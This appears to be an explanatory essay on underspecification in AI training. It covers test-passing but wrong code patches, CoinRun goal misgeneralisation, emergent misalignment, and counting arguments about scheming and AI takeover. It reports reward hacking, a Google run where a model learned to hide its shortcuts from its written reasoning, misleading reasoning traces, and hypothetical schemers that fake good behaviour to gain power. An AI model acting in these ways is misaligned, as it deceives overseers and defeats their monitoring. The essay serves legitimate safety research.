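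Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed other cases. The rest had smaller faults, such as a wrong data type.

Letting a model revise its patch until it passes a set of visible tests produces more patches that also pass hidden tests, but also more that pass only the visible ones. In an experiment with 449 tasks, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*) found that 229 patches from one model passed the visible tests before revision, and 50 of those failed hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests and 64 of those failed hidden ones. This was a net gain of 8 patches that passed both sets and 14 that passed only the visible tests. A second model gained 9 and 13, respectively. This can happen without any intention to game the tests, because the model revises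 its patch only to pass the tests it can see.

### Why stronger tests reject valid patches

The expected result for a new SWE-bench test usually comes from the developers' own patch. That patch also settles details that the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message or the handling of unusual inputs. A test that requires one of these details rejects every patch that settles it differently, even if the developers would have accepted either version.

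It can be hard to tell a fault from a choice the specification leaves open, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. An issue in Django, a web framework, was a request for a new way to pass a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 AI-written patches do not. The original tests used only text passwords, so all 25 passed. They fail the stronger tests, which include a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, although their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

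The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that their new tests for 53 of them were tied to details of the developers' patch. They rewrote or removed those tests, and the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number to 1,683, or 15.2 per cent.

A later recheck suggests that some overly strict tests remain. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, took 60 Django patches that the stronger tests reject and 30 that they accept. They relabelled 8 of the 60 as correct, mostly because the failing test checked something like the name of a helper function. They also relabelled 3 of the 30 as wrong, which left 55 wrong patches. A language model judged that for 32 of these 55, the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Because this judgement came from a model and the sample covers a single project,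 the result can't be used to correct the overall rate of 19.8 per cent, but it indicates that a good part of that rate depends on how one reads the issues.

Researchers can also demonstrate the problem by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for *SWE-Gym*, another collection of programming tasks, used for training. For each suspicious check in the tests, a coding agent wrote a patch that follows the task description but differs from the official fix in the detail being checked. If the tests reject that patch, they require something the description may not. Language models still had to judge whether the alternative patch was reasonable. In nearly all cases, the missing requirement was added to the description and the tests were left unchanged. This makes the hidden part of the specification explicit, whereas relaxing the tests would loosen it.

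Human judgement doesn't fully settle such cases either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches.

### Why wrong patches dominate one set and not the other

Wu and colleagues' November 2026 audit, the broadest review of this evidence, compares 33 studies. They do not calculate an overall rate of incorrect patches, because the studies start from different sets of patches and use different definitions of "correct". The same caution applies to the figures below. PraPR, which Wu and colleagues also cover, is a later system that makes small mechanical changes to compiled Java programs.

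| Source of patches | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Basis of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, all programs except PHP | 2,558 | 99.7% | Inspection |
| SPR, PHP | 197 | 92% | Inspection |
| GenProg | 110 | 95% | Inspection and new tests |
| PraPR | 1,988 | 96% | Existing labels |
| Three AI systems | 877 | 8% | All of the developers' tests |
| Top 30 AI systems | 11,041 | 20% | Strengthened tests |

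Better tests are not the main reason for the contrast. If every correct patch passes, then among the patches that pass,

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}),$$

where the probabilities on the right describe the candidates before testing. Suppose a search space has 50,000 patches, one of them correct, and 300 wrong ones pass. The tests then let through only 0.6 per cent of the wrong patches, but the wrong patches that pass still outnumber the correct one by 300 to 1.

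CodeStory, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied, attempted 500 tasks. The benchmark's tests rejected 189 of its attempts, and the developers' other tests showed that 26 more were wrong. If the remaining 285 are all correct, the benchmark's tests passed 26 of 215 wrong patches, or 12 per cent. That is 20 times the rate in the first example, but the patches that passed still include about 11 correct ones for every wrong one, because more than half of CodeStory's attempts were correct.

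Besides the tests, a language model can use the description of the issue, which SPR and GenProg don't use, and what it learned from a vast amount of human code. Language models and these tools both condition on passing a test suite, but they start from different base distributions. Simplicity bias similarly shapes the base distribution of randomly drawn networks.

The same knowledge probably makes a model's mistakes harder to detect, because they tend to look like reasonable fixes. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review their 90 patches. Even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted 45 per cent of the patches labelled wrong, though some of those labels are disputable.

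The table cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the source of the patches. The older studies used bugs in programs like PHP and gzip, while SWE-bench uses reviewer-screened issues from Python projects. The test suites also differ. The classical systems searched until a patch passed the tests, whereas the AI systems submitted one patch per issue without seeing the tests. A classical system can also produce thousands of passing patches for one bug, so a few bugs may dominate its total. The standard of correctness varies too. All of Long and Rinard's correct patches match the developers' own, while a patch in the last two rows counts as wrong only if a test exposes an error. Finally, the models may have seen the official fixes in training. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that models given only the issue text can name the files to change much more often for SWE-bench than for other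 projects.

SPR and Prophet offer a cleaner comparison because they use the same search spaces, bugs and tests, and differ only in the order in which they try patches. SPR follows hand-written rules. Prophet uses a collection of successful human patches to estimate how likely each patch is to be correct. The standard spaces contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and the first plausible patch was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet. On the programs other than PHP, Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 5 of 6 bugs, although wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones there by hundreds to one. Prophet did better without any change to the set of patches that pass the tests. By analogy, developers who can't make a specification stricter may still get better policies from it by choosing a better source of candidates.

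## How trained models behave where the specification is silent

Training doesn't sample uniformly from the policies that meet a developer's conditions. When several kinds of behaviour fit the training data equally well, training often produces one kind far more than the others. Researchers can find out which by training models and testing them in situations the data leave open. These experiments measure which behaviour training tends to produce, but they prove nothing about the full set of policies that meet the conditions.

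### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held out from training but behave differently when deployed.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ others per day at first, and infected people recover at a rate of $\gamma$ per day. Early on, cases grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$, so the early figures determine the difference between the two numbers but not the numbers themselves. If the early growth rate is 0.2 per day, for instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $\gamma = 0.1$ fits exactly as well as $\beta = 0.6$ with $\gamma = 0.4$. With $R = \beta/\gamma$, the share of the population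 that is infected at the peak is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R},$$

which is 30 per cent for the first pair and 6 per cent for the second. A computer that fits the model to early cases could return either pair, depending on something as minor as its starting guess.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied much more. A developer who chose a copy by its ordinary test score would leave its performance on pixelated pictures to chance.

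### The CoinRun agents

Random seeds produce scattered differences, but training can also consistently favour one unintended behaviour. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a reward. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

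The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

More training of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Those levels contain no information about which goal is right, though even one level with the coin somewhere else would provide some. In the 2021 experiments, misgeneralisation became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

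*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even limited variety in coin placement was enough for agents to learn the intended policy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The training data did not require this, because it included no coins in the rest of the level. An agent that ran to the last fifth and only then looked for a coin would also have met every condition.

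The 2023 experiment kept the coin at the right-hand end during training. Its agent kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards there, and the researchers report that it correctly pursued the coin. The new levels included situations where the two goals differ, but nothing in them indicated which goal was right, so the choice must have come from the design of the learning algorithm.

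Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a mistake. In a maze game from the 2021 study, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. The training levels fit both the goal of collecting lines and the goal of collecting yellow things, so choosing the gem was misgeneralisation only if the researchers wanted the agent to collect lines.

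### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can leave a similar choice open. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful replies to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training data presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone didn't cause it.

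Later experiments fine-tuned models on bad advice instead of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 questions outside their training topic, with eight replies to each. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned replies 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for financial advice and 27.3 per cent for sports advice.

At least two policies fit such data. One gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves as before, and the other is harmful on every subject. The measured rates lie between these extremes, but far from what the narrow policy would produce.

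Soligo and colleagues compared the general solution with the narrow one and found the general one much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model is enough to fit the data, and stable if it still fits after that change is disturbed.

A made-up model with two adjustable numbers shows how both measures can favour the general solution. Suppose $g$ affects every answer the model gives and $n$ affects only medical answers. Both start at zero. The harmfulness of medical answers is $3g + n$, and that of all other answers is $3g$. The factor of 3 means that the model is already very sensitive to $g$. If fitting the bad medical advice requires a harmfulness of 3, every pair with $3g + n = 3$ is a solution:

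| Solution | $g$ | $n$ | Size of the change | Harmfulness outside medicine | Largest effect of a 10% disturbance on the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely narrow | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 32% |
| Purely general | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 11% |
| Found by gradient descent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 10% |

The size of the change is $\sqrt{g^2 + n^2}$, and the disturbance shifts $g$ and $n$ by a tenth of that size. Gradient descent raises $g$ three times as fast as $n$, because harmfulness depends on $g$ three times as strongly. It stops once the data fit, and by then nearly all the harmfulness has spread to other subjects. The narrow solution fits the data just as well, but developers would need to add a condition to reach it, such as a penalty for changing answers outside medicine.

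Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a less harmful solution without such a condition. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice several times, varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps at each stage. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest gap between such runs was small, and it shrank further as they asked more questions. All the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are equally bad outside finance. They tested only one model, one dataset and one way of varying the training, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

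### Where the general solution comes from

In the two-number model, fine-tuning arrives at the general solution because $g$ already has a strong effect before fine-tuning begins. There is evidence that language models contain something like $g$. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that are present before any harmful fine-tuning and shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

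In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Manually strengthening single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of replies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that, besides shifting the model towards darker characters, fine-tuning damages its ability to keep different characters apart.

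The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but both caused some. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach bad behaviour, so part of the effect may be that any further training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

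Other results suggest that models reach the general solution less reliably than the early experiments implied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths were matched, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce earlier experiments in which models that learned to cheat at their training tasks became broadly misaligned. The open models it tested cheated consistently but showed serious misalignment in only some of the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same replies, and describes why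 narrow training generalises so broadly as an open question.

The direction of generalisation also depends on the data. In Anthropic's experiment with chats about ethical dilemmas, training on one kind of situation removed misbehaviour in a quite different one. Developers can benefit from a general solution when its rule happens to be the one they want.

Attempts to remove emergent misalignment can leave a model that passes the usual tests but still misbehaves elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts themselves ask for the bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models showed no misalignment on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues that resembled the harmful training data. The remedies often made misbehaviour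 rarer even when these cues were present. The specification "behaves well on the standard tests" therefore allows both the models developers want and models like these.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In the CoinRun and fine-tuning experiments, the unwanted behaviour earned full marks from the start. A training run at Google shows what can happen when a new condition penalises one form of unwanted behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the run, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) also acted, by mistake, on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

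According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 per cent more common.

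The penalty in effect added a condition to the specification, which now required a good score and no writing about shortcuts. Doing the task properly meets both requirements, and so does taking a shortcut silently. Google wanted less hacking, but a policy that hacks openly can meet the new condition by changing what it writes without changing its solutions. In many cases training made that change. The ratio of openly discussed shortcuts to silent ones fell from about 8 to 1 at the start of training to less than 2 to 1 at the end.

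The 61 per cent figure does not measure the fall in openly discussed shortcuts, because a model can use fewer hacking-related terms and still mention most of its shortcuts. If the number of openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61 per cent while shortcuts overall became 26 per cent more common, about 73 per cent of shortcuts would have been silent at the end of the run, instead of 36.4 per cent. Nearly two thirds were still visible in the reasoning, so the model met the accidental condition only in part.

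This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The attempt to reproduce broad misalignment with open models produced a similarly surprising result. When researchers added a standard penalty for drifting too far from the way the original model writes, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning misleadingly described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

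### Right once and right every time

A test that asks each question only once also can't show whether a model would answer correctly every time or only usually. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change the names, order or layout. Each of the 18 models tested answered every question six times.

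The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on 16 tries in a row, four for each question in a family. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on that measure, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model gives $c$ correct answers in six tries at a question, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

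$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

The score for a family is the product of this number over its four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. Its accuracy on single tries is 23/24, or 96 per cent, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

Even so, 86 per cent is higher than random errors would produce. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each try, would get all 16 tries right only 61 per cent of the time. The models do better because their errors are concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

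The close variants give evidence about how models behave in untested situations. A model that fails a question because it lacks some ability should fail the variants too, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four questions were unrelated, its predicted family score would be 77.4 per cent, close to the actual 80.5. Different models, however, often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. Particular wordings or pictures therefore cause trouble for models from several companies, and test designers can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

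These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and they selected variants in a similar way. The questions weren't trivial for people either, since individual volunteers working without tools got 91 per cent of the originals right.

Most of the errors also give little evidence about competing policies. About 73 per cent were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, which plainly fail the specification. But in 8 per cent, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose wording the researchers had changed. "Work out the answer" and "recall the usual answer" give the same result when a well-known riddle appears in its usual form, but can give different results when a detail changes, much as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

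### Frequent in training, common in the solution set

None of these experiments shows what share of the solution set behaves in a given way. The two-number model makes the reason easy to see. Gradient descent from zero always ends with a harmfulness of 2.7 outside medicine. Now suppose someone instead draws $g$ and $n$ independently from normal distributions centred on zero and keeps only pairs that meet the condition $3g + n = 3$ almost exactly. The average harmfulness outside medicine depends on how widely each number varies:

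| Standard deviation of $g$ | Standard deviation of $n$ | Average of solutions drawn at random | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.7 |

The trained model is a typical solution under one base distribution but an unusual one under the other, where typical solutions are nearly harmless outside medicine. Training has the same outcome in both cases, so the outcome can't show which base distribution applies or whether the trained model is typical.

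More training runs would not show what most solutions look like. If 50 independent runs all ended in general misbehaviour, one could be 95 per cent confident that training of this kind ends in the narrow solution less than 6 per cent of the time. But that bound applies only to how often training reaches narrow solutions, which could still make up almost the whole solution set. Fine-tuning runs also usually start from the same model, so they may explore only the region around it.

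Producing the rarer kind of model shows only that such solutions exist. The sampling experiments could compare typical solutions with trained ones directly for very small networks, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. Researchers also tend to study setups where they expect something to go wrong, as the choice of questions in *Humanity's First Exam* shows. The published failures are therefore a poor guide even to how often ordinary training goes wrong.

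Researchers can measure how training changes the frequency of a behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible. In Google's accidental run, that pressure was a penalty on the wording of the reasoning. Removing the penalty would address the cause of the silent shortcuts, and developers wouldn't need to know how many policies take them.

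## Arguments that count possible AI goals and plans

Nobody can draw a random policy for an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so some writers have instead reasoned about what such a draw would contain. They argue that most of the goals or plans that could pass a developer's tests are dangerous, and that developers should therefore expect to get a dangerous one. No theorem or measurement establishes these informal counting arguments for language models, and their strength depends on the base distribution each one assumes.

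### A random plan that succeeds

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible plans written in a formal language, weighted by length. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

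Part of the reason is that anything able to complete such a hard task would have to acquire knowledge and technology that also allow many dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed, almost whatever its aim, if it gathers resources and removes threats, an idea known as instrumental convergence. People's bodies and the food and air they need are resources, and people are also a threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the task itself, whether or not the system is self-aware or counts as an agent. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe but thinks the vast majority are not.

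This is guess-and-check applied to plans, with success as the specification. Suppose 1 per cent of all plans involve seizing the world's resources, and these plans succeed 1,000 times as often as the others. They then outnumber the other successful plans by about 10 to 1. If they succeed only 10 times as often, they make up just 9 per cent of successful plans. The result also depends on how plans are weighted by length. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, a safe plan that takes 20 more bits to write than a dangerous one is about a million times less likely, while one that takes 20 fewer bits is about a million times more likely. Bensinger explains why dangerous plans would succeed more often, but doesn't estimate how much more often or compare their lengths with those of safe plans. The quantilizer bound can't show whether most successful plans are dangerous, because so few random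 plans would succeed that the bound allows any amount of harm.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that although power may help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it, still less that they would pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. This example applies less well to a random plan, which isn't constrained by other values. Thorstad's point about how much power agents would seek applies better, since a plan that needs only one large laboratory may not benefit from taking over the planet.

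Bensinger's argument needs a second claim, that AI developers are on course to build something similar to a random plan. Bensinger thinks they are building powerful general search processes, and that training on human data doesn't change this, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model isn't a cloud. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this kind of reasoning to creationist calculations of the odds that a protein would assemble itself by chance. Those calculations leave out natural selection, which produces working proteins through many small changes to earlier ones. AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems and move in steps, so the number of possible minds is little evidence of which ones they will build.

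Gyges is right that a large space doesn't make a search hopeless, but a search that starts from human work can still produce bad solutions. GenProg started from working programs written by people, and most of its passing patches just deleted something. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster and objects only to calling it inevitable.

### Models that score well for different reasons

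Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that does well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode (a self-contained round of training). A model could score well because its goal is to get the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, provided that doing well in training is a good way to pursue it.

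According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, one should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because more schemers than non-schemers would score well. Carlsmith notes that "more" is loose here, because the set of possible goals seems infinite and one needs a way of measuring it.

Carlsmith doubts the strict argument because it treats all the high-scoring models as equally likely. In a simplified version of Carlsmith's analogy, Bob ate out in an area with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 per cent if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50 per cent if each cuisine is equally likely. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may hardly matter. Training may similarly be more likely to produce one kind of model than another.

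Even an enormous majority of schemers might not matter much. Suppose they outnumber other high-scoring models by $2^{100}$ to 1, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to single out a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million. This works only if something in training favours non-schemers, since schemers score just as well by assumption. Carlsmith thinks training might favour non-schemers, because scheming probably has disadvantages that training would select against.

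The hazy counting argument is the version that persuades Carlsmith, though Carlsmith calls it "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of a model that does well in training so that the laboratory's staff get pay rises, since only a very particular goal would lead to that.

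### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of such arguments. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on the new ones. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by the same reasoning one should expect training to produce them. In practice, trained networks usually generalise.

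Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible tables of answers is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables match the answers to the 992 problems the network trained on. In a table drawn uniformly from these, each of the other answers is right with probability 1/19,999, so a typical table has the right answer to only about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million sums. The chance that at least half of them are right is roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks generalise to new sums. The parody also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

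Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing uniformly from the functions that fit the data. In the sampling experiments, networks with random weights also do far better than random tables because of simplicity bias, which suggests that the error is in counting tables. The parody therefore doesn't refute an argument that counts weights.

Belrose and Pope say their criticism applies equally to the hazy argument, because one could also say that there are many ways to overfit. But the hazy argument gives a starting point to someone who doesn't know what training favours. Experiments have since shown what training favours in the case of overfitting, so researchers no longer need that starting point there, but there are no comparable results for scheming.

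### Counting programs instead of tables

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the essay counted the wrong things. He argued that a counting argument should cover all the ways of implementing a function, and that a simple function can be implemented in far more ways than a complicated one.

Another commenter suggested treating a network as a one-megabyte (8-million-bit) program file. If a table of the training data takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ files contain the table. If a general rule for the same data takes only a kilobyte, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files contain the rule. Files with the rule outnumber files with the table by $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ to 1. Most solutions generalise when counted this way,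 so the parody fails.

Steven Byrnes later used the same reasoning in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay to defend a counting argument about goals. A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". If the goal takes up 20 bits and only one setting of them means helpfulness, a random setting gives that goal about once in a million draws.

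Byrnes argues that training wouldn't remove the other settings if the system can scheme, because it would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so all million settings would pass. If the system can't scheme, the settings that lead to wrong answers fail, and helpfulness may be one of the few left. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if other reasons rule out scheming as a realistic possibility. Byrnes also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is evidence against schemers, though perhaps very weak.

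Critics questioned whether the original arguments had counted programs at all. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had said there was "essentially only one" model whose internal structure gives it exactly the goals people have. That makes sense if models are counted as functions, but many settings of the weights can compute the same function. When asked about this after the talk, Hubinger said that "model space" usually meant either the weights or the functions they compute on all inputs.

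Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking AI, extended the objection. Turner wrote that counting weights would be more appropriate than counting functions, but that nobody understands weights well enough to say what share of them produces a schemer. Hubinger agreed about the lack of understanding. Counting programs for an idealised computer avoids that problem, but Turner considered it even less relevant than counting functions, because nobody has shown that neural networks learn in a similar way. Hubinger replied that the idealised computer was only a simple framework for showing the mistake in the parody, and acknowledged having no airtight proof that deception is likely.

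Measurement can't settle this yet. To use Scherlis and Belrose's method, researchers would have to recognise which regions of weight space contain schemers and add up the probabilities of all those regions.

### The principle of indifference

The strict counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which all outcomes are treated as equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle because the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. It works for the six faces of a die, which are designed to be equally likely. But applying it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest implies that dice often balance on a corner. Applying it to whether an event happens or doesn't gives every event a probability of 50 per cent.

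Bertrand's paradox is a classic example of the problem. It concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The chord is longer if it passes within half a radius of the centre.

- If one picks the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle between the opposite corners.
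- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2, because half of the points are close enough to the centre.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area.

All three methods are uniform in some respect. The question has no single answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

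Thorstad finds a similar weakness in the theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 about agents that act optimally for a given set of rewards. Roughly, the theorems show that most ways of rearranging those rewards among the possible states of the world favour actions that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

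Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In a simplified version, an agent chooses one state to stay in permanently, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. With one shutdown state and three alternatives, the agent chooses shutdown a quarter of the time. If 97 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, it chooses one of them 97 per cent of the time. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can fix the problem by adding harmless states. But the count was a poor guide all along if a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same. Turner has since called these theorems irrelevant counting arguments.

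In May 2026, a post on the online forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. The author argued that nobody can say what proportion of possible goals is friendly without knowing how training selects among them. One reader replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare under almost any measure without a lot of specific information built in.

The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". As a comparison from biology, the author suggested that only a tiny share of the genomes that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to build a process that makes harmlessness as common as evolution makes legs. By the end, both thought that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that the details of how developers train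 a system matter more.

The reader's claim about measures may well be true, but it has an exception for specific information, and training data contain a lot of specific information about people. The claim therefore doesn't show that friendly goals are rare under the distribution that training produces. However, a language model that has learned what people value may still not act on those values.

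Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay had a similar dispute. One argued that under every measure that seems reasonable, AI systems end up caring about something other than human values. Another asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out what deep learning already does well. For instance, language models taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow instructions in other languages. According to this commenter, placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of levels was enough to fix the problem in CoinRun, although astronomically many strange policies fit those levels too.

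### Whether an AI's goal is a separate part

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else in a situation. If an AI system's goal explained its behaviour, one could count goals without counting behaviours, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in this way. The simplest form of the view holds that a network has a "goal slot", and that if someone replaced its contents, the rest of the network would pursue the new goal just as skilfully.

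Belrose and Pope favour goal reductionism, the view that a goal is only a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. On this view, training produces many habits that depend on context, and people may sum these up by saying that the system wants something. They also argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep much knowledge that its actual task never requires. Networks trained as a whole for one task also usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

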